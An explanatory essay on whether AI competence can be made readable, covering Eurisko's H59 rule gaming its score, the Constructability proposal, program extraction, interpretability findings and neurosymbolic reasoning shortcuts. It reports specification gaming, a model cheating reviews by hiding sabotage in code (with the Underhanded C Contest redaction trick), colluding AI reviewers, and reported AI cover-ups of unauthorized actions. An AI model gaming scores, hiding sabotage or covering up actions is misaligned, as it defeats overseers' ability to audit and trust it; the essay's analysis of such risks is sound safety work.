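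An earlier paper, *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986), criticizes AM for never recording that it had, in effect, sorted lists into classes of equal length. That fact remained implicit in CANONIZE, where neither the rest of the program nor a user could access it. Readability can therefore suffer even in hand-written code, because important parts of the reasoning may be left implicit and a helpful label such as "Numbers" may reflect the programmer's understanding rather than anything the program represents.

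Lenat came to see AM's success as something of a fluke that depended on the match between Lisp and mathematics. Haase thinks this is only half the explanation. Multiplication was one small change away from AM's starting definitions, so even a blind search would have found it. In his view, AM's real achievement was defining intermediate concepts, such as numbers, that made later discoveries stand out. He is less impressed by Eurisko, Lenat's remedy for AM's decline. Eurisko was supposed to keep its heuristics suited to new concepts by evolving them, but its heuristics about heuristics came to resemble general principles that a designer could have built in from the start. Haase still thinks such heuristics are needed to choose among the many directions a search could take.

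Eurisko's results in mathematics were also mixed. After about 500 hours, it had considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics, but it found no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Researchers also disagreed about how well these programs had been studied. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up experiments on why it succeeded and failed, whereas Haase praised Lenat for returning to AM's failures when most researchers would have moved on.

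### Making rules pay for credit

H59 succeeded because it could sign its name without giving anything up. Designers of other rule-based systems ran into similar trouble and tried to solve it with something like an economy. In the classifier systems that John Holland developed in the 1970s and 1980s, each rule specifies a message to post when a certain pattern is present. Rules bid for the chance to post, and the winners pay their bids to the rules whose messages gave them the opportunity. A reward from outside thus passes back, step by step, along the chain of rules that led to it. But many rules can post at the same time, so rules that researchers called parasites may collect some of the payments by adding useless messages alongside the useful ones.

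In the 1990s Eric Baum proposed a system with stricter ownership, in which only one agent, a small program, controls the world at a time. The others bid for control, and the highest bidder pays the current owner. The new owner keeps any reward that arrives during its turn, along with the price it gets when it sells. An agent that pays 40 for control, does nothing and sells for 40 gains nothing. To make a profit, it must earn a reward or leave the world in a state for which the next agent will pay more. Under a comparable rule in Eurisko, H59 would have had to buy a share in each conjecture at a price that reflected the conjecture's value, so it would not have profited from signing it.

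Ownership rules determine which part of a system receives a reward, but they cannot correct a reward for the wrong thing. If the Traveller organisers had paid Baum's agents for victories, an agent that found the trick with the 101 crew members would have been entitled to its payment under those rules.

### Would anyone notice the next H59?

H59 was a case of specification gaming, since Lenat's scoring method gave credit for a name in a slot and H59 put its name there. But it also resembles a wrong learned objective, because nobody wrote it and it stayed in the system due to a score that was only a proxy for useful work. Johnson's remark that H59 had, in effect, learned how to cheat makes it sound more deliberate than it was. H59 was a piece of code that happened to raise its own Worth, and it did not plan or represent a goal.

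End-to-end training would have handled this fault better. It credits each parameter only for its own effect on the score, so a part that contributes nothing gains nothing from the rest of the network's success. Eurisko scored each rule separately and relied on a written record of what each rule had done. Any design that scores its parts separately needs some protection against unearned credit, however readable the parts are.

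Readability helped Lenat work out what H59 was doing. It helped less with noticing the problem, because an extraordinary number had drawn his attention to it. If H59 had signed only some of the valuable conjectures and settled at 700, he might never have looked at it. Readability also did little for the repair, which depended on preventing the rules from changing a small piece of code.

Some of these advantages would hold up better than others in a system with millions of rules. The protected layer could stay small, and a computer can easily sort a million scores. It could also test a suspicious rule by deleting it and running the system again. Eurisko, for example, would have made the same discoveries without H59. But a useful rule with an exact duplicate would look equally dispensable, and two rules that exploit the score together might each look harmless. Deletion tests also work on neural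 networks, so they aren't an advantage specific to readable code.

Understanding the rules would be harder than reading them. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* describes three rules for cleaning up chemical spills, each of which says to put lime on a different acid. If the lime runs out, lye can replace it in two of the rules, where lime only neutralizes the acid. In the third, for sulphuric acid, lime also turns the spill into a solid that settles out, which lye does not do. The difference appears only in the rules' justifications, and Lenat observed that experts rarely state these. If a machine wrote the rule, there may be no expert to ask, and a reader who understands every line may still not know why the system keeps it.

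## Whether general competence can be written as readable code

A person could read every rule in Cyc and Eurisko, but neither program was generally competent. Researchers disagree about whether any readable program could be. Some argue that general competence consists of an enormous number of small, overlapping patterns that people cannot put into words, such as what makes an animal look like a cat. Each pattern depends on many others, so they think competence needs an opaque core, a learned component that people cannot read. Others argue that competence is finite, however large, and seemed impossible to write down only because people write code slowly, and that AI systems can now write it for them.

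A finite program is not necessarily readable. A neural network, for example, can be printed as a list of billions of multiplications and additions, but people could not learn how it works by reading the list. The dispute is over whether a different program could do the same job while being short enough, and divided clearly enough, for people to follow.

### Growing a program by reviewed changes

The AI safety researchers Segerie and Gédéon argue directly for readable code in *Constructability* (2024), which they describe as armchair reasoning. Under their proposal, developers start with a simple program in ordinary code. When it fails at something, a language model proposes a correction as a pull request, a code change submitted for others to inspect. Automatic tests check the affected module on its own, language models review the new code, and people audit it. The program then runs in a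 simulation before anyone uses it in the real world. Its version history shows where each change came from and why it was made, a record that end-to-end training does not provide.

Where plain code is too hard to write, the plan allows small neural networks, each limited to one narrow task, such as spotting a wheel. The program does not keep learning after release, since that would invalidate the audit.

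Segerie and Gédéon estimate how much code general competence would need from how much a person could learn. Somebody who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million. At 10 lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, about as many as in Apple's macOS. They also cite a forecast that the developer of a language model in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work. By comparison, building IBM's Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took about 100 person-years.

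Cyc's 30 million rules did not bring it close to general competence, which counts against this estimate. The comparison is rough because a Cyc rule is not the same as a line of code, but it suggests that the number of concepts is not the main difficulty. For example, nobody knows what the ten lines allotted to "cat" in the estimate would be.

### Chess, backflips and Minecraft

The chess engine Stockfish is the best evidence that a program can improve greatly without becoming unmanageable. Between versions 1 and 10 its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 Elo, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. With that rating gap, version 10 would be expected to score about 99% in a match against version 1. Stockfish used no neural network until 2020. An automatic system tested the proposed changes.

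But chess suits this method unusually well, because its rules fit on a page and a computer can play thousands of games to find out whether a change helps. The developers also keep changes that win more games, whether or not anyone understands why they work. For example, a programmer may see that a change made a bishop worth slightly more without knowing why the new value is better. In 2020 the developers added a neural network to judge positions because the engine played better with it.

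Segerie and Gédéon next discuss a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip. Researchers trained it with about 900 human judgments of its attempts. They also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip. A later system, Eureka, used a language model to write and revise reward functions, which stayed short and outperformed those written by human experts. But this code only defined the task by scoring the robot's behavior. Eureka used the scores to train an opaque neural network to move the robot, and that network could still learn the wrong objective.

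Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, comes closer to the proposal. A language model writes a short program for each new skill and adds it to a library. People can read these programs, and Segerie and Gédéon would remove any dangerous ones, such as a skill for fighting humans, before releasing the agent. However, Voyager calls the language model again whenever it needs another skill. If developers freeze the library and remove the model, the agent can no longer learn anything they did not anticipate, but if they keep the model, the agent still relies on an opaque system.

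### The flower classifier

To test whether the approach could handle perception, Segerie and Gédéon built a prototype that recognizes flowers in photographs. They used software to cut the photographs into segments, which they sorted by hand into petals, disks (the centres of flowers), leaves and stems because the AI models they tried were too unreliable. Small networks each learned to recognize one part against a black background, so they could not rely on the surroundings. A network with just 25 parameters combined the petal and disk detectors to detect flower heads. Another of the same size combined flower heads, leaves and stems to classify the whole picture.

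The modular prototype was right 76% of the time on a balanced set of images, where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network trained end to end scored 92%, so the prototype made three times as many errors.

The relative sizes of the two systems are uncertain. An early version of the post said that each modular network was limited to 1,000 neurons and that the ordinary network had 1,000 parameters. A reader asked whether this was a typo, since a network with 1,000 neurons normally has far more than 1,000 parameters. The post now gives both figures in parameters. Even so, the leaf and stem detectors together have 1,920 parameters, so the modular system did worse despite being about twice as large or more.

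The system was easier to repair, though. Segerie and Gédéon could see that the petal detector worked on a particular image and the disk detector did not. They also replaced the petal detector with one they had trained separately on slightly different data, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. This suggests that the rest of the system relied on it to detect petals, not on some accident of its training. But the experiment covered only flowers, and people had chosen the parts in advance. When Segerie and Gédéon asked the language model Claude to list parts from images, the list grew in proportion to the number of images, so a list for the whole visual world would be very long.

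### Making the programmer readable too

In Constructability, the ability to write programs stays inside a trained language model, even if the finished product contains no such model. AlexNot is an attempt to do without that model. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes it as a readable program that writes other readable programs, with no neural network anywhere.

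They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so nobody can program the answers in advance, but all the rules draw on basic ideas such as movement, counting and sameness. The median human attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

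AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the examples. In its general form, this principle means minimizing

$$L(\text{program}) + L(\text{examples} \mid \text{program})$$

where L(program) is the length of the program and L(examples | program) is the length of the corrections needed to reproduce the examples from its output. A program that lists the colour of every square needs no corrections, but it is as long as the examples themselves. "Mirror the grid" is much shorter and, if it is the right rule, needs no corrections either. AlexNot finds such programs by evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the better ones. Pattern-matchers based on the same basic ideas as the puzzles guide it towards promising changes.

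AlexNot solved the equivalent of 16 of the 120 puzzles in the public evaluation set, or 13.33%. Each puzzle took 30 seconds on one processor and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24.03%, and scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, which hosts the contest. AlexNot therefore probably solves some puzzles that NVARC misses, although the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles.

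The best scores are now much higher than these. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private set and that four teams passed 85%, in results released on December 4. Faisal attributes the year's progress partly to symbolic reasoning and partly to systems that adapt while they work on a puzzle, so end-to-end training alone does not explain the results.

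AlexNot shows that a readable program can solve some unfamiliar problems with very little compute. This is weaker evidence that general competence doesn't need an opaque core, because the puzzles use only ideas that their designers could list, and the dispute is about knowledge that nobody can list. Case and Danger want systems that are more symbolic than today's, but they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

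Large neural models have been more successful at writing readable code for unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small video games without telling it the rules or the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had language models write the rules of each game as a program, test it against everything they had seen so far, and use it to plan their moves. With its parameters unchanged, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this procedure and 95.35% with it.

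OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra writes compact symbolic notes about the games as it plays. Gary Marcus, a longtime advocate of symbolic AI, calls this vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but wants to know how robust the ability is. These results show that models can quickly turn a lot of specific knowledge into code. However, each program contains the rules of only one game, and the ability to work out the next game remains in the model's parameters.

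### Extracting programs from trained networks

Another approach is to train a network to do a task, recover its learned method as code, and then discard the network. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed this in *Provably safe systems* (2023), and they also aimed to prove that the recovered code is safe.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues tried to turn small neural networks into readable code in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). Their method, MIPS, first trains a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. It then simplifies the network and looks for a regular pattern in the memory's values, so that it can replace them with whole numbers or bits. Next it tabulates how each input changes the memory, searches for a short formula that fits the table, and writes the formula as Python code. This can work for binary addition because adding two numbers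 digit by digit requires remembering only whether to carry a one, so the network needs just one bit of memory.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved 30 by writing code directly. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 missed, GPT-4 solved 11 that MIPS missed, and neither solved the other 19. Extraction can therefore find programs that a language model misses. But these were small algorithmic tasks for which people already knew that short programs existed, and nobody knows whether a short program exists for holding a conversation.

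### Can people read the core itself?

Researchers have not extracted a program from a large language model, but they increasingly understand its parts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire used to be pessimistic about understanding them, because early studies had found neurons, the individual units of a network, that seemed to mix unrelated concepts. A famous one responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review.

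In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and that 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons even by its most generous measure. Many neurons that seem to have mixed roles started with one idea and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

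Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

Researchers can understand individual neurons and still know little about what they do together. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two working years to go through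 a single token in the largest model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a label for each neuron does not explain how thousands of them produce a decision.

Two leading research teams no longer mainly aim to explain models fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because developers need to investigate misbehaviour that is already happening and models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

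Neither team has shown that full understanding is impossible, and some researchers still pursue it. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes isolated circuits (groups of connected neurons) that a person can often understand completely in a day. But neurons chosen at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret.

The change of priorities matters more for program extraction than for monitoring. A monitor can be useful if it detects a dangerous intention most of the time, even if much of the network remains unexplained. Replacing the network with code requires understanding every mechanism its competence depends on. Cammarata's findings weaken the claim that the core must be opaque, but they do not yet provide a way to rewrite it as code.

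### Finding a wrong goal in the code

Segerie and Gédéon expect that if AI systems did manage to write general competence as code, wrong goals would be much easier to find, because developers could keep the part that defines the program's goal separate from the rest. But they acknowledge that misgeneralization could recur, with code implementing "go to the right" instead of "target the coin". They would address this by reorganizing the code, asking language models to explain it, and simulating what it does. They consider their argument for safety somewhat weaker than their argument for feasibility.

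Inner misalignment can recur when code is developed by proposing changes and keeping the ones that pass tests, because this is also a search that selects on behaviour. However, people can now read the result. This is a strong safeguard for a short program, since no competent reviewer would mistake an instruction to keep moving right for an instruction to find the coin.

In a large program, the goal may not be written in any one place. Imagine software for a delivery company in which one module declines orders that are likely to arrive late, and another predicts lateness from recent deliveries in the same district. A reviewer could reasonably approve both. But after one bad week the company might stop serving a district, even though the code contains no rule to do so, and without new deliveries there the prediction would never improve.

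A reviewer also has to consider that the language model proposing the changes may have an unwanted objective of its own. Segerie and Gédéon would therefore confine the model to a laboratory and release only the audited programs. They think this would require an international agreement. They also adopt the working hypothesis that they can neglect "deep deception", which is a large assumption given that Lindsey mentions attempts by Claude and other AI systems to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Hiding a purpose in a large program is harder than covering up one action, but these systems are becoming better programmers.

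People can already hide intent in code that looks innocent, and programmers competed to do so in the Underhanded C Contest. The 2008 task was to write a program that blacks out part of an image but secretly lets someone recover it. The winning program replaced every digit of each brightness value with a zero, so a bright pixel changed from 255 to 000, while a dark pixel stayed at 0. Both looked black on the screen, but anyone who opened the file could tell them apart. A test that checked whether the area looked black would have passed, and a reviewer who noticed the fault could have taken it for carelessness.

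An auditor who wants to rule out sabotage of this kind must therefore rule out ordinary bugs as well, which takes a lot of work. Segerie and Gédéon admire SQLite, a widely used database program with 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that ratio, their 100 million lines would need 59 billion lines of tests. Strict coding rules, such as a fixed limit on how often each loop can repeat, make automatic checking easier but restrict what programmers can write. Formal proofs can establish more than tests can, but they take even more work. AI reviewers could do most of the reading, but they too have opaque cores, and a reviewer with the same unwanted objective as the author might approve the code.

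The auditors would have some advantages over people who inspect a neural network. They could run each module separately, take as long as they needed, and have models from several competing developers review the same code. A model sabotaging the code would have to get its flaws past every reviewer. If the auditors recognized even one flaw as deliberate, they would have reason to distrust everything else that model had written.

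## Neurosymbolic hybrids and the concepts they learn

Designers of neurosymbolic systems keep a neural network but give part of its work to explicit rules, hoping to constrain the system without understanding the network or rewriting it as code. How much they can constrain it depends on how they divide the work. In some systems, the network turns raw input, such as a photograph, into symbols, and the system applies fixed rules to those symbols to reach conclusions. In others, the network proposes steps, and a symbolic engine checks them or works out what follows from them.

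### From pictures to symbols

Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* (2026) describes a project that feeds the output of neural networks into a set of rules. The networks will look for defects in images of welds, and a web of engineering knowledge will trace each defect to its likely causes, such as moving the electrode too fast. A welder will be able to follow the links and decide whether to accept the advice. The team is still building the system and has not reported results.

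Researchers know more about how this design behaves on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images from which a system must decide what a car may do. An overview of the field, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, uses a simplified version with one rule, to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The network looks at an image x and gives a probability for each concept. The rule then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts c that require stopping:

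$$P(\text{stop} \mid x) = \sum_{c\ \text{requires stopping}} P(c \mid x)$$

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent. The car may go only if neither is present. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of stopping is 0.92.

DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this type, never makes a decision that contradicts its rules, given the concepts it has detected. Other designs guarantee less. Semantic Loss, for example, penalizes the network during training for breaking the rules but does not apply them afterwards, so the finished network may still break them.

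People write the rules in these systems, and the network learns the concepts that the rules use. Because labeling concepts is expensive, developers usually label only the final decision, and training works backwards through the rules to adjust the network. Suppose a rule makes a car stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If an image is labeled "stop", raising the probability of either one reduces the error. The label does not determine which of them was in the image.

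### Right answers from wrong concepts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, studied what happens when the network settles on the wrong one. They define a reasoning shortcut as a network that gets the best possible training score with concepts that do not match the true ones. In symbols, its parameters θ satisfy

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \max_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(\theta') \quad \text{and} \quad p_\theta(C \mid X) \neq p^*(G \mid X)$$

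where the score 𝓛 measures how much probability the system gives to the correct labels, C is the concepts the network reports for an input X, and G is the concepts that are really there. Since the score is already at its maximum, more training will not correct the mistake.

In one driving example, a network learns to report pedestrians as red lights, but the car still stops every time it should. A developer then reuses the network in an ambulance, adding a rule that allows it to ignore red lights in an emergency. Although the ambulance's rules are correct and anyone can read them, it drives at pedestrians in an emergency because the network reports them as red lights.

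In a smaller example, two images show the bits a and b, and the label is a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Flipping both bits never changes whether they differ, so the system gets every label right even though it gets every concept wrong. Now suppose a developer reuses the network to compute a AND b, which is 1 only if both bits are 1.

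| True bits | Bits the network reports | XOR: correct answer / system's answer | AND: correct answer / system's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The system is right on two of the four inputs, which is worse than a program that always answers 0. But its errors are systematic, because it reliably detects when both images show a 0. Anyone reading its rule would think it detects when both show a 1.

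Because the rules are explicit, developers can count the possible shortcuts before they train anything. If α is a way of reading the true concepts g, and β is the rule that turns concepts into a label, the number of shortcuts is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} \; - \; 1$$

The sum counts every reading that gives the right labels, and subtracting 1 removes the intended one. The formula covers only networks that always read the same concepts in the same way. A network that processes one image at a time has four possible readings of a bit: correct, swapped, always 0 and always 1. Only the correct and swapped readings fit the XOR labels, so there is one shortcut. A network that processes both images together can report either of two pairs of bits for each label. With four possible inputs, that makes 2⁴ = 16 readings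 and 15 shortcuts. For three bits, there are 4⁸ − 1 = 65,535 shortcuts.

### Measured concepts and tested remedies

Marconato and colleagues ran the three-bit version in 2023 with every combination of bits in the training data. They tested DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, the last of which turns rules into formulas with degrees of truth. For each design they collected 30 runs that predicted the labels almost perfectly, and all 30 had learned a shortcut. No run learned a shortcut when the network had to process each bit separately.

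That remedy works less well than the result suggests. If the same network reads all three bits and swaps 0 and 1, the XOR label changes, so training penalizes the swap. With only two bits, the swap leaves the label unchanged, so training does not penalize it.

The researchers also trained systems to add pairs of handwritten digits, using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. A network might read 4 and 8 as 5 and 7 and still get the correct sum, 12. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100. Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 on the sums but 0.3 on the digits, although they already processed each digit separately.

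Three remedies usually did little to improve the digit score when used alone. One required the network to keep enough information to redraw the image, another encouraged it to use all the digits, and the third provided labels for some of them. Together they raised the score to 98.5 for Logic Tensor Networks and 96.2 for DeepProbLog, but only to 47.2 for Semantic Loss. Another remedy was to train one network on two tasks. In a separate experiment, systems trained only to add scored about zero on the digits, while those trained to add and multiply scored at least 98.3. Similarly, training on XOR and AND together would rule out the swapped bits.

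On the full driving task, which has 21 concepts, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on its decisions and 39.4 on its concepts. Training with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the decision score to 68.2. The overview by Marconato and colleagues, revised in August 2026, lists four remedies that researchers have tried on this task, including concept labels, and none of them eliminated the shortcuts.

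Researchers have recently tried to make the remedies less demanding. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled example per concept. In the XOR case, one labelled 0 would rule out the swap if the network treats all images of a 0 alike. Takemura and Inoue significantly reduced shortcuts on handwritten digits by tying each network output to one logical statement (*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, 2026).

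*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the way XOR treats 0 and 1 alike. The overview describes software that searches for such ambiguities in advance. It also describes training 5 to 10 networks that each learn a different interpretation of the concepts, which exposes any ambiguities afterwards. Where the networks disagree about a concept, the labels do not determine its meaning, and a person can label a few examples of it.

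These methods suit small sets of concepts that people have named in advance. A system that must also learn its rules can have far more shortcuts, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong concept. In that case, labelling the concepts does not guarantee that the system learns the right rule. Large pretrained models may start with better concepts, since their training data includes the same things in many contexts. However, the overview cites tests in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts.

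### How far the likeness to goal misgeneralization goes

The case of the swapped bits resembles that of the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin. In both, an unintended pattern fits the training examples as well as the intended one does. More varied examples can therefore help, but more examples of the same kind would not.

However, a system can learn a wrong concept without having a goal. The XOR network turns an image into a bit, but it does not choose actions or steer towards an outcome. If all its bits are swapped, a developer can repair the system by swapping them back. An agent that heads for the wall has learned a behaviour, and renaming its internal variables would not send it to the coin.

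A wrong concept becomes more dangerous when a rule uses it to state a goal. The overview discusses an agent that Umili and colleagues built in 2024. It has to reach a pickaxe and a gem, then go to a door, while avoiding lava. People write this task as a formal rule, and the agent learns from rewards to recognize the objects. Since the rule treats the pickaxe and the gem alike, the agent can confuse them without losing any reward. If a developer then gave it a correctly written goal of fetching only the gem, it could competently fetch the pickaxe instead.

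Mislearned concepts also affect a system's explanations and the proofs about its behavior. A car that stops for a pedestrian may report that it saw a red light. An engineer may prove that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is on, but the proof does not establish that the symbol is on when a person steps into the road.

### Networks that propose and engines that check

A network that only proposes steps has less influence over the result, because the symbolic engine does not rely on it to determine what is true. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system Google DeepMind announced that year. It solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students. A symbolic engine first deduces everything it can from the problem. If that doesn't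 produce a proof, a language model suggests an extra point to add to the diagram, and the engine tries again.

For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, the model can add the midpoint of the third side. A line to that point divides the triangle into two matching halves, and the engine can finish the proof. But there are infinitely many points to choose from. To train the model to pick useful ones, the researchers generated random diagrams and had the engine deduce facts about them. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of the proofs used extra points.

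AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 IMO geometry problems. Its symbolic engine solved 14 alone, and 18 with human-written rules for choosing which points to add to the diagram. GPT-4 solved none when it wrote complete proofs, but the engine solved 15 when GPT-4 suggested the points.

Later work suggests that the symbolic part contributes more of the performance. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, solved 21 of the problems with symbolic methods alone, including an older method that turns geometry into algebra. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, solved 25 by adding points at random and running an engine about 20 times as fast. Like AlexNot, their system has no neural network. It solved 28 after they added rules for finding promising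 points, such as a point where three lines happen to meet.

Duan and colleagues also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong. A symbolic checker guarantees a result only if its rules, its code and the translation of the problem are all correct.

In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) improved AlphaGeometry's engine and replaced its language model with a stronger one based on Google's Gemini architecture. The new system solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the old one, and all 30 problems in the original test.

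AlphaProof applies the same division of labour to other parts of mathematics. It works in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that suggests the next step and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. A search procedure uses both to decide what to try. The system loses one point for each step, which encourages short proofs.

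AlphaProof's network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from human proofs in Lean. Next, a language model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones, which AlphaProof practised proving or disproving. Faulty translations did little harm at this stage, since AlphaProof could still practise on them. This phase took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variations and trains on them before trying again.

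At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with AlphaGeometry2, it reached silver-medal standard, although it needed days of computation. *Aristotle* (2025) reports gold-medal-level performance on the 2025 IMO problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) notes that two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for university students.

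These systems have also solved problems outside contests. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. AI systems have since produced machine-checked proofs of much more famous conjectures.

### Sending questions to exact solvers

Outside mathematics research, a simpler hybrid can help a weak model. In *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026) ran a small language model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a credit card. The model alone answered at most 37.3% of their test questions correctly. They added a router that sends arithmetic, algebra and formal logic to exact solvers and leaves only word problems to the model.

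The router first replaces each word or symbol with one of 12 types, such as "number" or "operator". It then follows a small diagram of states that accepts some sequences of types and rejects others. An algorithm learned these diagrams from 40 labelled examples and from the language model's answers about what belongs in each category. A person can inspect the diagrams, unlike a network's parameters.

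The complete system scored 98.3% when the model could write up to 512 tokens on each word problem, and 78.0% when it could write only 30. An agent with the same model and solvers, which had to decide when to use them, scored 58.7%. The agent also did badly on word problems, so the structured questions make a better comparison. The system with the router got all of them right, while the agent scored 95% on arithmetic, 76% on algebra and 59% on logic. The agent often failed to call the logic solver or wrote a faulty request to the algebra solver.

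This gain in reliability is useful, but the routing test was easy. It had only 100 questions, in four clearly different categories, and routing rules the researchers wrote by hand also sorted them perfectly. *SymbolLKG* (2026) describes a system that has to choose between logic solvers whose questions look more alike. A large language model picked the right solver for 86% of 500 questions, but only 53% of those from one dataset, whose wording resembled that of questions meant for a different solver.

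### Reliable answers and unknown objectives

None of these results measures what objective the network has learned. AlphaProof's training rewarded short proofs, and the network may have learned that objective or another that merely coincided with it in training. For many purposes the difference doesn't matter, because if Lean accepts a proof of the statement a mathematician asked about, the proof is valid whatever objective the network learned. This is a safety benefit that doesn't require anyone to interpret the network's internals.

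This protection is limited because a checker can only reject bad proposals. If the network finds a proof and does not propose it, the result looks the same as if it had found nothing. A checker also cannot control which of several acceptable answers the network offers. In mathematics almost any valid proof will do, but two computer programs can pass the same check and still differ in important ways. For example, a checker might confirm that a hospital's staff schedule has no gaps and that nobody works too many hours. The network could still give all the night shifts to the same few nurses, and the checker would accept the schedule unless somebody had written a rule against it.

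The checker must also receive a correct translation of the question. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes Logic-LM, in which a language model translates an ordinary question into formal logic and a solver answers it. If the solver reports an error, the model tries to repair its translation. This catches formulas the solver cannot process. A well-formed translation that misstates the question produces no error, so the system can give a valid answer to a different question from the one the user asked. As with the swapped bits, the reasoning is sound but the symbols do not mean what the user thinks.

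### Marcus's case and the reply

Gary Marcus argues that AI needs both neural networks and symbols because each is good at what the other does badly. Networks learn from messy data, such as photographs and ordinary text, but can fail on cases unlike their training examples. A symbolic rule for addition works even for two numbers nobody has added before, whereas a network that learned addition from examples may get them wrong. In their 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus concluded that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine the two approaches.

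Results from existing hybrids support much of this. The small model on the Raspberry Pi got 48% of arithmetic questions right, while an exact calculator got all of them right. GPT-4 solved 15 more geometry problems with a symbolic engine than without one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) predicts that AI mathematicians will use neural networks to guide the search and symbolic methods to ensure valid results.

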